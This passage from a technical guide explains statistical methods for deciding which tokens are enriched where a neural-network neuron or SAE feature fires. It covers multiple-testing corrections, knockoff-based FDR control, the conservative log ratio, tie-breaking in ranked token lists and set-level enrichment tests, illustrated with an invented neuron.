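With p-values from Fisher's test, " court", " the", " tribunal" and the surname pass all four correction procedures. A token type that occurs only once, when the neuron fires, has a p-value of 0.01 and fails all four. The surname passes only because Fisher's test ignores clustering, which none of the procedures corrects for. If its p-value comes from swapping or shifting activations instead, the surname fails all four.

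Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrate the difference with a clinical trial of the drug clodronate in breast cancer patients, which compared 18 outcomes. The trial's report called all six p-values below 0.05 significant, without correction. Two of them remain significant after Bonferroni correction, and four after Benjamini-Hochberg.

The difference between the Benjamini-Hochberg and Bonferroni cutoffs grows with the number of comparisons. If each of 512 neurons had 400 tokens that passed, Benjamini-Hochberg applied to all 10.24 million comparisons would still have a cutoff of 0.001, because its cutoff depends on the share of comparisons that pass. The Bonferroni cutoff would be 512 times stricter than for one neuron.

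Token counts don't exactly meet the conditions for Benjamini-Hochberg. Each position holds only one token, so a firing on " court" can't also be a firing on " the", which makes the counts negatively correlated. But the correlation is only about −0.0004 for two tokens that occur 400 times each. Benjamini and Yekutieli mention that for two negatively correlated test statistics, a closely related test exceeds its target error rate only very slightly. They also describe the dependence that produces the worst possible error rate as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice".

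Topics create a stronger, positive dependence. If a neuron happens to be on throughout a document about fishing, the counts for all the fishing words rise together. The FDR can still be 5% on average, but the false positives come in groups, so many texts would produce almost none and a few would produce dozens.

Studies in related areas have used different corrections. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, tested which parts of an input affect a model's prediction. They used Benjamini-Hochberg and found that the false discovery rate stayed within the target in simulations, even where theory did not guarantee it. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests 6,320 possible connections among 80 biological neurons, of which about 316 would pass a 0.05 threshold by chance if none were real. It uses Benjamini-Yekutieli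 with a more lenient target of 10%, partly because the researchers could check the results against independent maps of the wiring. With that many tests, this is about as strict as Benjamini-Hochberg with a target of 1.1%.

Benjamini-Hochberg is probably adequate for a list of tokens that someone will check on new text. Benjamini-Yekutieli or Holm is safer if the list itself is the final result.

### Tokens too rare to pass

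A token type's count can take only a few values, so its p-value can take only a few as well. The lowest possible p-value is roughly the base rate raised to the number of times the type occurs, which is 0.01 for a type that occurs once, 0.0001 for one that occurs twice and 10⁻⁶ for one that occurs three times. The Bonferroni cutoff is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the 6,000 types that occur once and the 2,500 that occur twice can't pass, even if the neuron fires every time they occur.

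Bonferroni nevertheless counts them in the 20,000. Tarone's method leaves them out, because a token that can never pass can never be a false positive. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) gives the rule as a formula. If κ(σ) is the number of tokens whose smallest possible p-value is no higher than σ, the cutoff is the largest σ for which

σ × κ(σ) ≤ 0.05.

For the invented neuron, 11,500 types remain, so the cutoff is 0.05 / 11,500, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. Types that occur three times can still have p-values that low. Removing the other types raises the cutoff by less than a factor of two here, but the increase can be very large when most candidates are rare, as with the 400 million possible pairs of tokens.

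The number of testable tokens depends on the neuron's base rate. At a base rate of 10%, a token must occur at least six times to pass Bonferroni's cutoff, while at 0.1%, two occurrences are enough. If an SAE feature fires only twice in a million positions, any token type that occurs once and has the feature fire on it gets a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the cutoff. The error rate is still under control, since such a feature would rarely fire on a type that occurs once by chance. But a single firing is a poor basis for a description, so a minimum occurrence count is useful for features that rarely fire.

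Krummenauer and Hommel, in *Improvements and Modifications of Tarone's Multiple Test Procedure for Discrete Data*, point out that the results of Tarone's original version aren't monotone in the chosen error rate. Raising the error rate can make additional tokens testable, which increases the divisor and can lower the cutoff. This doesn't happen for the invented neuron at error rates between 2% and 5%, because the same 11,500 types are testable throughout.

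A further improvement is to use every value that a p-value can take, not just the smallest. For a type that occurs three times, the possible values are about 10⁻⁶, 0.0003, 0.03 and 1. At a cutoff of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, its chance of a false positive is therefore only about 10⁻⁶, so the cutoff can rise until these chances add up to 5% across all types. Zhu and Guo (2017) developed versions of Bonferroni and Holm that do this and are more powerful than Tarone-type procedures. *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) makes a similar change to FDR control.

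Benjamini-Hochberg is still valid for such p-values but becomes conservative. At its cutoff of 0.001, types that occur once can't produce false positives, and the 2,500 types that occur twice produce 2,500 × 0.0001 = 0.25 on average. The other 11,500 types produce at most 11.5 on average, so the expected number of false positives is below 12 rather than 20.

### Filtering by occurrences and filtering by firings

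A minimum of three occurrences also leaves 11,500 types, and a researcher can apply it without special software. Filtering this way is legitimate because Fisher's test treats a token's occurrence count as fixed and only the placement of those occurrences as random. Knowing that an unrelated token occurs 60 times therefore doesn't make a false positive more likely than the test allows.

Working in genomics, Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) showed in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* that filtering first and testing only what remains can detect more real effects, if the filter is independent of the test statistic when there is no real effect. Some published combinations of filter and test did not meet this condition and could produce more false positives than intended. *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to measuring gene activity, similarly recommends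 excluding genes with low average counts before correcting, because its tests have almost no chance of detecting a difference in them.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't work properly if the tokens were chosen by how often the neuron fired on them. Suppose 1,000 token types each occur 60 times and have no relation to the neuron. About 22 of them will have three or more firings by chance. A researcher who keeps only those 22 and corrects for 22 tests ignores the other 978, which are the evidence that the 22 are coincidences. All 22 have p-values of 0.022 or less. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% compares the largest with 22 × 0.05 / 22, or 0.05, and declares all of them enriched. Bonferroni does better, but its chance of at least one false positive is still about 29% instead of 5%.

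A minimum enrichment ratio has the same effect, because all 1,000 types occur equally often and a higher ratio just means more firings. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) states that, in general, the correction is biased unless the filter is equally likely to remove unrelated cases at every p-value. A filter on firings removes mostly those with high p-values.

A researcher can safely require a minimum number of firings after a Bonferroni or Holm correction for all 20,000 tokens, because removing tokens from the list can't add a false positive. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the same requirement can raise the share of false positives. If 20 of 400 significant tokens are false positives and the researcher removes 300 true positives, that share rises from 5% to 20%.

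### Taking the best score from each shuffle

Shuffling can correct for the number of tokens as well as for repeated words and long firing spans. The researcher shuffles the activations using whichever scheme suits the claim, scores all 20,000 tokens, and records only the highest score. After repeating this 1,000 times, the researcher sets the cutoff at the value that the highest score exceeded in 5% of the shuffles. A token in the real data that scores above this cutoff has a higher score than chance usually produces for even the top token out of 20,000.

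This is the Westfall-Young procedure, and it controls the family-wise error rate. It relies on the condition, roughly, that real enrichment of some tokens doesn't change how the scores of unrelated tokens behave. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) used the procedure to find patterns that are more common in one class of data than in another, based on the same two-by-two table. The paper found that reliable results take between 1,000 and 10,000 shuffles. Bonferroni was often much too strict for its data because many patterns contain one another, so their tests overlap. The shuffles account for that overlap automatically.

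Calculating a separate p-value for each token takes far more shuffles than the best-score method. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that a p-value from B random shuffles can't be lower than 1 / (B + 1). To reach Bonferroni's cutoff of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a researcher needs about 400,000 shuffles. With only 1,000, no token could pass, not even " court". Testing all 512 neurons this way would require about 205 million shuffles. With the best-score method, the researcher can still use 1,000, applying each shuffle to every neuron and recording the best score over all 10.24 million neuron-token pairs.

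Many programs report the p-value as the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, which can be zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had a real effect. No correction for multiple comparisons could remove them, because zero is below every cutoff.

The p-value from Fisher's test is a better score than the enrichment ratio. It doesn't need to be a correct probability here, because the shuffles show how small it tends to get by chance. The enrichment ratio doesn't work because in practically every shuffle the neuron will fire on some token type that occurs only once, which gives the maximum ratio of 100. The cutoff would then be 100, and no token could exceed it.

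Even so, tokens that cluster in a few documents can set the threshold for all the others. If swapping activations between documents often gives some repeated surname a Fisher p-value of 10⁻²⁰, " court" will still pass at 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷, but " tribunal" will fail at 10⁻⁶, even though its three occurrences are in three different documents. A score based on differences between documents, such as the t-test described earlier, would reduce this problem for tokens that appear in enough documents.

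### A knockoff study of SAE features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) applies a different kind of FDR control to SAE features. It uses *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that serve as a control group, to identify which features help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Because it tests features against sentiment labels, it doesn't show which tokens are overrepresented when a feature fires.

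Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences through Pythia-70M and recorded the activations of 32,768 SAE features in one layer. Estimating the correlations between features requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation, then followed the general knockoff method from *Panning for Gold* (2016).

Each feature gets a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other features but that the researcher generates without using the labels. Swapping a feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Enkhbayar trained a classifier on the features and knockoffs together and calculated

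W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W at or above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

The result was t = 0.158, with 129 features selected at a target FDR of 10%. At most 11 features can therefore have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

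In a knockoff test, the null hypothesis is that a feature "adds nothing", meaning that it is independent of the label once all the other features are known (Barber, Candès and Samworth, *Robust inference with knockoffs*, 2018). An enrichment test doesn't condition on the other features. The token " pursuant" can be enriched merely because it appears in legal documents, whereas a knockoff test would check whether it adds information beyond the other legal words.

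Adapting knockoffs to tokens would also raise a problem that Burns and colleagues identified. The text up to a given position completely determines a neuron's activation there, so changing almost any token in that text changes the activation slightly. If the input were the full text and the label were the exact activation, the null hypothesis would be false for nearly every token. Enkhbayar's study avoids this problem because its labels come from people.

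The study's error rate depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from the features' averages and correlations, assuming the activations followed a multivariate normal distribution. But SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-ranked features had an activation rate of only 5.2%.

*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tests this approximation on simulated data in which the relevant variables are known. The approximation kept the FDR under control for several distributions, including one with discrete values, but failed for variables with occasional extreme values and for sparse variables, where only 30 out of 100 were non-zero at a time. SAE activations resemble the sparse case in some respects, although the non-zero variables in that simulation all had the same value. Barber and colleagues proved that the possible increase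 in the FDR depends on the error in the assumed distribution, so a good approximation can increase it only slightly.

Fan, Gao and colleagues proved in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) that normal-distribution knockoffs can control the FDR in large samples even if the data aren't normal. Their proof covers importance scores that depend only on averages and correlations. Enkhbayar's scores were weights from a logistic classifier with a penalty on the size of the weights. Such weights generally depend on more than averages and correlations, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

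*Deep Knockoffs* describes a check that could help show whether the study met its 10% target. A researcher keeps the real activations, generates artificial labels from a known set of features, and counts how many of the selected features are false. Until someone does this for these activations, the study may or may not have met the target. An earlier application to image classifiers, *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023), also warns that matching averages and correlations isn't enough for data that aren't normally distributed.

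Enkhbayar also concluded that the other 383 features, about 75%, "represent noise or spurious correlations". This doesn't follow even if the FDR is exactly 10%. The FDR measures the share of false positives among the selected features, so a method with a low FDR can still miss many real ones. When Fan and colleagues applied knockoffs to data on HIV drug resistance with a target FDR of 20%, the method found between 10% and 64% of the variables that mattered.

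A feature can also carry plenty of information about sentiment and still not be selected because another feature carries the same information. The study's results suggest it may have missed some signals. W was positive for 332 features, of which 129 were selected. That leaves 203 unselected features with a positive W and 180 with a negative or zero W. Up to 11 of the 180 were at or below −0.158, so at least 169 were between −0.158 and zero. If the unselected features above −0.158 were all useless, positive and negative values should be about equally common among them. The surplus of up to 34 positive values is too small to be conclusive, but missed signals would produce a surplus in this direction.

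Enkhbayar's other evidence is that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. But the method selected features for their high W, so the gap would be large even if many unselected features carried weaker signals. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is for sentences the classifier was trained on, and the study gives no accuracy for the unselected features alone. Training a classifier on only the 383 unselected features and testing it on new sentences would show directly whether they carry information about sentiment.

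## Choosing, ordering and breaking ties among tokens

After a Bonferroni correction, 250 of the 20,000 token types in the invented text are significantly enriched for the neuron. A published description usually has room for ten or twenty, and readers tend to assume that the first few are what the neuron responds to. The researcher therefore has to decide how to order the tokens, how many to list and how to break ties, and each choice can change which tokens appear.

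### Four ways to order the same tokens

The table ranks five of the tokens in four ways. The lower bound in the last column is the lower end of a confidence interval for the ratio.

| Token | By p-value | By ratio | Bonferroni filter, then ratio | By lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " court" | 1 | 3 (tie) | 2 (tie) | 1 |
| " the" | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The surname | 3 | 3 (tie) | 2 (tie) | 2 |
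| " tribunal" | 4 | 1 (tie) | 1 | 4 |
| A type that occurs once and fires | 5 | 1 (tie) | removed | no rank |

Sorting by p-value favours common tokens such as " the", and sorting by ratio favours tokens with high ratios by chance. The significance filter removes those chance results, but " tribunal" then ranks first with only three occurrences. Sorting by the lower bound puts " court" first, above the surname, which has the same ratio but a tenth as much data.

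Linguists mostly rank words by strength of evidence. Sönning (2023), in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*, surveyed 47 keyword studies and found that about 80% relied on the log-likelihood test. He then tested how well 32 measures identified verbs typical of academic writing. He divided a large collection of academic texts and fiction into 100 subsets, ranked 700 verbs in each, and checked how many of the top 223 were among 223 verbs from an established academic word list. A random order would get about 32% right. Log-likelihood got 48%, and the best measures, which compared texts instead of pooled word counts, got 75%. Their rankings also varied less from one subset to another.

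Sönning acknowledges that the test may favour measures that combine frequency with spread across texts, because the word list's compiler used both. Verbs in academic prose are also very different from tokens at positions where a neuron fires. Still, the result is a reason not to rank tokens by log-likelihood out of habit.

The usual alternative is to filter words by significance and then rank them by a ratio, but Evert argues that the filter hardly reduces the ratio's bias towards rare words. A tutorial from SIGIL, an online statistics course for linguists, compares 43,878 of Donald Trump's tweets with 13.9 million others, counting each word once per tweet. Of 21,780 candidate words, 3,492 pass a Bonferroni-corrected filter. When these are sorted by log ratio, nine of the top ten never occur in the reference tweets, and most are hashtags. Sorting by G² gives a completely different top ten,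 including "be", "will" and "great".

The software in that tutorial filters by G², but an exact test is better because G² overstates the significance of rare tokens. Suppose a neuron has a base rate of 2% and fires on all three occurrences of a token. The token's G² is 23.5, above the corrected cutoff of 22.2, so it passes. But its exact p-value is 8 × 10⁻⁶, above the Bonferroni cutoff of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so it fails the exact test.

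Printing only the highest ratios after Benjamini-Hochberg adds a second filter, which can raise the share of false positives. *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019) shows this in leukaemia data. Benjamini-Hochberg selected 163 genes, and 151 of them also showed a large enough change in activity. The 5% false discovery rate no longer applies to those 151. The paper instead calculates a bound that holds however the researcher picks the subset. With 90% confidence, at least 127 of the 151 were real discoveries.

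Another solution is to account for the second filter when setting the p-value cutoff. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) does this with a method called Focused BH. The fewer tokens the second filter leaves, the lower the cutoff has to be.

### The conservative log ratio

In 2022 Evert proposed the *conservative log ratio*, a single score for both filtering and ranking words. It compares word frequencies in a target text and a reference text. For a neuron, the target is the F = 10,000 positions where it fires, and the reference is the M = 990,000 others. The calculation has four steps.

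1. For each token, count the k occurrences on which the neuron fires and the n − k on which it does not.
2. Calculate an exact two-sided binomial confidence interval, from π₋ to π₊, for k successes in n trials. The significance level is α = 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tokens tested.
3. Convert both ends to log ratios with the formula log₂[(M / F) × π / (1 − π)].
4. If the converted interval includes zero (no difference), set the score to 0. Otherwise, use the end closer to zero.

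For a neuron, π is simply the token's firing rate. The lower end of the interval, π₋, is the rate at which k or more firings out of n would have a probability of exactly α / 2:

Σ C(n, j) × π₋ʲ × (1 − π₋)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α / 2, summing over j from k to n.

With 20,000 tokens, α is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and α / 2 is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. The neuron fires on all three occurrences of " tribunal", so the sum has one term, π₋³. Setting that term equal to α / 2 gives a π₋ of 0.0108, which converts to log₂(99 × 0.0108 / 0.9892), or 0.11.

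| Token | Firings / occurrences | Estimated log ratio | Lower bound on firing rate | Conservative log ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " court" | 120 / 400 | 5.4 | 20% | 4.6 |
| The surname | 12 / 40 | 5.4 | 5.6% | 2.6 |
| " the" | 750 / 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.26% | 0.3 |
| " tribunal" | 3 / 3 | infinite | 1.08% | 0.1 |
| A type that occurs once and fires | 1 / 1 | infinite | 0.0001% | 0 |

The estimated log ratio for " court" is higher than its PMI of 4.9 because the log ratio compares firing positions with non-firing positions instead of with the whole text. A score of 4.6 means " court" is at least about 25 times as common where the neuron fires as where it does not. Dividing the lower bound on the token's firing rate by the base rate expresses the same information as an enrichment ratio of at least 20.

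With the Bonferroni adjustment, there is at least a 95% chance that all 20,000 intervals contain the true values, provided the statistical model behind them is right. A researcher can therefore choose any ten tokens to print without invalidating their bounds.

That model treats positions as independent, which is why the surname still ranks second. Evert recommends counting documents where suitable. By that count, the surname scores 0, because the neuron fires on it in only 1 of the 27 documents that contain it. The neuron fires on " tribunal" in all 3 documents that contain it, and the token's score stays at 0.1.

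Simply counting documents instead of occurrences works only for tokens that occur about once per document. The token " the" occurs about 50 times per document, so a neuron that fired independently on 1% of positions would fire on it at least once in about 40% of documents, and the 1% base rate would be the wrong comparison. For common tokens, it is better to keep the position counts and drop any token whose p-value from shuffled or shifted activations is not significant after the correction.

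The scores of tokens near the limit depend on vocabulary size and the type of interval. " tribunal" would score 0 if the vocabulary had more than 25,000 tokens. With a one-sided interval, which R Documentation's *Compute best-practice keyness measures (corpora)* offers as an alternative for ranking every candidate, " tribunal" would score 0.45 and " the" 0.34, reversing their order. Neither order means much, and a researcher who cares about " tribunal" should collect more text. If the text were ten times as long and the neuron fired on all 30 occurrences, " tribunal" would score 7.4 and " court" 5.2. Conservative scores for different neurons are therefore comparable only if they come from similar amounts of text.

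A score of 0 can mean that a token's firing rate is close to the base rate or that there is too little data to tell. A token that occurs once has an interval so wide that its firing rate could be almost anything. But if a token occurs 50,000 times and the neuron fires on 500 of them, the interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.3, which is good evidence that the token's firing rate is close to the base rate. Evert's software includes a separate measure, in *R/keyness.R*, for finding tokens like this second one. It takes the end of the interval further from zero, so a small value means that any difference from the base rate must be small.

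### How strict the bound should be

Bonferroni may be stricter than a ranking needs. *Topconfects* (Harrison, Pattison and colleagues, 2019) simulated gene-activity data with a known order of genes by effect size, and checked how many of the true top 20, 100 and 500 each ranking method found. Ranking by p-value did poorly. Ranking by estimated effect did worst when some genes were much more variable than others, because the noisiest genes sometimes had large estimates by chance. Ranking by whichever end of an ordinary confidence interval was nearer zero did well, and generally better than ranking by the same bound with a family-wise correction.

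That result doesn't carry over to rare tokens. With ordinary 95% intervals, " tribunal" scores 5.4, ahead of " court" at 5.1. Each of the roughly 60 types that occur only once, and happen to do so when the neuron fires, scores 1.3, ahead of " the" at 0.5. The simulated genes all had the same number of samples, whereas thousands of tokens occur only once or twice. An uncorrected bound for tokens needs at least a minimum occurrence count or a separate significance filter.

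As a compromise, Harrison and colleagues test whether each gene's effect exceeds a minimum threshold, rather than zero, and correct the results to control the false discovery rate. They rank genes by "confident effect size", the largest threshold at which a gene still passes.

A binomial test can do the same for tokens. To test whether a token's enrichment ratio exceeds 5, the researcher compares its firings with a rate of 5% instead of 1%. The p-value for " tribunal" is then 0.05³, or 0.000125, which passes Benjamini-Hochberg if at least 50 tokens do. The Bonferroni bound supports a ratio of only 1.08 for the same token. With Benjamini-Hochberg, however, up to 5% of the tokens declared to have ratios above 5 will, on average, have ratios of 5 or less.

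The Bonferroni version is simpler for a short published list because readers can interpret each bound without adjusting for the number of tokens tested. It loses a few rare tokens, but that matters little when 250 pass.

### Where ties come from

Many tokens have equal scores. Every token on which the neuron always fires has the maximum ratio, here 100, and tokens with identical counts have identical scores under any formula. In SIGIL's comparison of spoken and written English, "saxophone", "sitcom", "blaster" and "barbarism" each occur twice in speech and 98 times in writing, so they tie on both log ratio and G². Such ties are common among rare tokens, because a token that occurs three times has only four possible firing counts, zero to three.

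Corrections also create ties. The conservative log ratio is 0 for every token without a significant difference, which for most neurons will be nearly the whole vocabulary. Programs that report Bonferroni-adjusted p-values multiply each p-value by the number of tests and cap the result at 1, so all tokens with an original p-value above 0.00005 tie at 1.

Very small p-values round to zero in single precision, the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, because it can't hold positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵. The p-value for " court" is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷, which double precision can hold.

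A careless formula can turn much larger p-values into zero. The lecture *Keyness* (Reinhart and Brown, 2025) has a table of the ten words most typical of fiction compared with academic writing. G² falls from 2,350 for "I" to 542 for "him", but the software gives a p-value of 0 for all ten. Elsewhere in the lecture, a G² of 530 has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁷, so the number format doesn't explain the zero for "him". The software probably calculates the p-value as 1 minus a probability very close to 1. In double precision, that subtraction gives zero for any p-value below about 10⁻¹⁶, which would include those for both " the" and " court".

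Rounding can create ties that change which model appears better. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied models that rank documents by relevance to a query. With scores in a 16-bit format, one model appeared to beat another by 75.0 to 74.5. Many of its documents had tied scores, and the software left them in dataset order, where relevant documents tended to come first. Averaged over all orders of the tied documents, the first model lost by 68.4 to 74.2. Calculating only the final scores in 32-bit precision removed most of the ties and confirmed that the first model was weaker.

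Token tables have a similar default order. Researchers usually store scores in an array arranged by vocabulary index, the number that the tokenizer assigns to each token. A *stable* sort leaves equal items in their original order, so tied tokens come out with the lowest index first. Sorting in ascending order and then reversing the result puts the highest index first. Not every sort is stable, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, guarantees the original order only if the user sets the "stable" option, according to its documentation.

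At least 61 types tie for the invented neuron's top ratio of 100. If a researcher prints the top 20 using a stable sort, the list will contain the 20 tied types with the lowest indices, so whether " tribunal" appears depends on its index in the vocabulary. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of fragments, so low indices tend to go to fragments that were common in the tokenizer's training text. A list of coincidences may therefore look more coherent than a random selection would.

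### A rule fixed in advance

The following rule removes most of these ties by storing scores precisely and breaking the remaining ties with information about the tokens.

1. Calculate the logarithm of each p-value directly and use it for the significance filter. For " court", the base-10 logarithm is −136.7, which any number format can hold.
2. Sort the tokens that pass by the lower bound, without rounding it.
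3. If two bounds are equal, put the token with more occurrences first.
4. If the occurrence counts are also equal, put the token whose firings come from more documents first.
5. If the tokens still tie, put the lower vocabulary index first.

To get the logarithm in the first step, a program can calculate the logarithm of each term in Fisher's sum and factor out the largest term before adding. It must not calculate the p-value first, because a very small p-value can round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

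Occurrence counts break ties between tokens with equal scores but different amounts of data, which can happen when a researcher sorts by ratio. They would place " tribunal" ahead of all the types that occur once. Document counts break ties between tokens with identical counts. If another token also had 12 firings in 40 occurrences, but in 12 documents, it would rank above the surname. The vocabulary index carries no evidence about the neuron and is used only to make the result repeatable.

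The index is suitable for breaking ties because it doesn't change when someone repeats the analysis with the same tokenizer. A row number in a table of counts may change, for example if several processes count different parts of the text and add tokens as they finish. Lin and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, measured this effect in a search engine that broke ties by internal numbers assigned during indexing. They indexed the same collections five times and got slightly different results each time. Most differences were in the fourth decimal place of the evaluation scores, but they reached about 0.006 for tweets, which tie more often because they are short. Using the documents' permanent identifiers solved the problem but typically slowed searches by about 20%. For a table of 20,000 tokens, the extra time is negligible.

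The researcher should write down the tie-breaking rule before looking at the tokens. Otherwise they can easily justify whichever rule keeps " tribunal" and drops an unrelated fragment.

### Ties at the cutoff

The tie-breaking rule affects the order of tied tokens within the printed list and, when a tie crosses the cutoff, which tokens appear. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) describes a ranking of 196 scientific publications in which 185 had the same score as at least one other. The cutoff for one top-20 list fell within a group of five tied publications, three of which made the list, so the result of comparing it with another top 20 depended partly on the tie-breaking rule. The paper suggests repeating such comparisons with all tied items included, or averaging over the possible selections of tied items.

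When tokens tie at the cutoff of a list, it is usually best to print the whole tied group if it is small, since a list of 22 tokens is no harder to read than a list of 20. If the group is large, it is better to stop before it and state how many tokens tied at the next score. At least 61 types tie for first place by ratio, so there is nothing to print before the group. This suggests that the ratio is the wrong score for this list, and a different tie-break won't fix that.

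Tokens separated only by vocabulary index, the last tie-breaker, should count as tied when we choose which to include, because a lower index is no reason to include one token and leave out another.

Some uses, such as a prompt that asks a language model to describe the neuron from 20 examples, require an exact number of tokens. Breaking ties at random is reasonable there because it doesn't systematically favour common fragments, as breaking them by vocabulary index can. Others can reproduce the choice if the researcher records the random seed (the number that starts the random generator). But the order is still arbitrary, and a researcher could try several seeds and keep the most appealing list.

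Repeating a random tie-break shows how much the results depend on it. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) tested 100 random orders of tied search results, each with a recorded seed. The share of relevant results found in the top five changed for 12 queries in one dataset and 9 in another. For a single group of tied tokens, the researcher can calculate and report each token's chance of appearing without a simulation. If five tokens are tied for three places, each has a 60% chance.

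### Fixed-length lists and thresholds

A top-k list contains the k highest-scoring tokens, while a threshold list contains every token above a chosen score. Top-k lists are easy to compare across neurons, but they don't show how many tokens qualified. If only three tokens qualify for a neuron, a top-20 list sorted by conservative log ratio has 17 tokens with a score of 0. The tie-breaking rule above would fill those places with the most common words in the text.

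Short lists are also sensitive to a single bad entry. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ranks tokens by an SAE feature's average activation and inserts the top three into other text to see whether the feature responds. It requires pairs of tokens to occur at least three times and triples at least twice, but sets no minimum for single tokens. A token that occurred only once, with an unusually high activation, could therefore take one of the three places by chance.

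A significance threshold avoids padding the list but can make it very long. Harrison and colleagues analysed breast cancer data in which 13,784 of 17,932 genes differed significantly between tumours and normal tissue, far too many to study individually. Similarly, the list of significant tokens can grow as more text is analysed.

A threshold on the lower bound limits the list to strong preferences. For example, requiring a conservative log ratio of at least 1 keeps only tokens that are at least twice as common at firing positions as elsewhere. " court" passes easily, while " the" and " tribunal" do not. The surname also passes unless the researcher has removed it by counting documents.

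The two approaches work well together. The researcher sets a threshold in advance, prints at most 20 of the tokens that pass, and states the total, as in "20 of 250". If only three pass, the list has three entries, and an empty list is a valid result.

The maximum number of tokens to list depends on the purpose. SIGIL's tutorial warns that ten keywords are far too few to judge a scoring method, and that using so few encourages researchers to choose settings that make the top ten look good. Someone comparing scoring methods should look at 100 or 200 tokens, even if the final description includes only a few.

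### Merging spelling variants for display

Variants of one word can take up several places in a short list. In SIGIL's ranking by log ratio, "#celebapprentice" appears twice in the top ten because the software labelled it sometimes as a hashtag and sometimes as a name. A neuron's list might similarly contain " court", "court", " Court" and " courts", which would make one finding look like four.

Merging spellings before scoring can raise or lower a score. Suppose the text also contained " Tribunal" three times and the neuron fired every time. Each spelling alone would have a conservative log ratio of about 0.1, but merged they would have six firings in six occurrences and score 3.5. If the neuron never fires on 200 occurrences of " Court", however, merging them with " court" lowers the score from 4.6 to 3.9. Merging words only when it raises the score would inflate the results, which is another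 reason to merge by a mechanical rule.

Merging variants only for display is safer. The researcher scores each vocabulary entry separately, then groups the variants on one line, at the rank of the highest-scoring one. The line should give separate counts for every variant that occurs in the text, including those that failed the test. An entry such as "court: 120 of 400 with a lower-case c, 0 of 200 with a capital" takes little more space than "court" and shows that the neuron distinguishes between the two spellings.

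Grouping should come before the cutoff, so that a list of 20 contains 20 different words. Different forms of a word, such as " court" and " courts", need more care than differences in capitals or spaces. Sönning combined all forms of each verb because he wanted a vocabulary list. But a neuron may respond to the difference between singular and plural, so it is better to keep those forms on separate lines unless their firing rates are similar.

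## Testing sets of tokens instead of single tokens

Readers of even a well-ordered list still have to work out what its tokens have in common. A researcher can instead define a set of tokens in advance, such as past-tense verbs or words in capitals, and test whether the set as a whole is overrepresented when the neuron fires.

Testing sets of tokens requires fewer comparisons than testing single tokens. With 20 sets instead of 20,000 token types, the Bonferroni cutoff for one neuron rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0025. Testing sets also uses evidence from words that are too rare to test alone. Suppose 50 past-tense verbs occur twice each in the invented text, and the neuron fires once on each of ten of them. Each of the ten has a p-value of about 0.02, which is far from significant after correction. Together, the 50 verbs have 10 firings in 100 occurrences, where 1 is expected, and Fisher's test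 gives a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁸. The result is also easier to interpret, since the set already has a meaning.

Geneticists developed set tests for similar reasons. In *Gene set enrichment analysis*, Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) compared two lung cancer studies. No single gene was significantly associated with patients' outcomes in either study after correction, and only 12 genes were among the 100 most associated with poor outcomes in both. When they tested sets of genes with related functions, 8 sets were significant in one study and 11 in the other, with 4 in common. They used a lenient false discovery rate of 25% because they wanted hypotheses to follow up.

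### Overlap tests

The simpler of two methods from genetics starts with a list of significant tokens and checks whether the list contains more members of the set than expected by chance. It uses Fisher's test again, but the table counts token types instead of positions, sorted by whether each type is on the list and whether it is in the set.

The result depends on which types go into the table. The invented neuron has 250 significant tokens. Suppose 10 of them are in a set of 200 fairly common legal words. If the table includes all 20,000 types, the expected overlap is 200 × 250 / 20,000, or 2.5, and the p-value is about 0.0002. But 8,500 of those types occur only once or twice and could not have been significant. If the table includes only the other 11,500, the expected overlap is 4.3 and the p-value is about 0.01, which is no longer significant if the researcher tests 20 sets.

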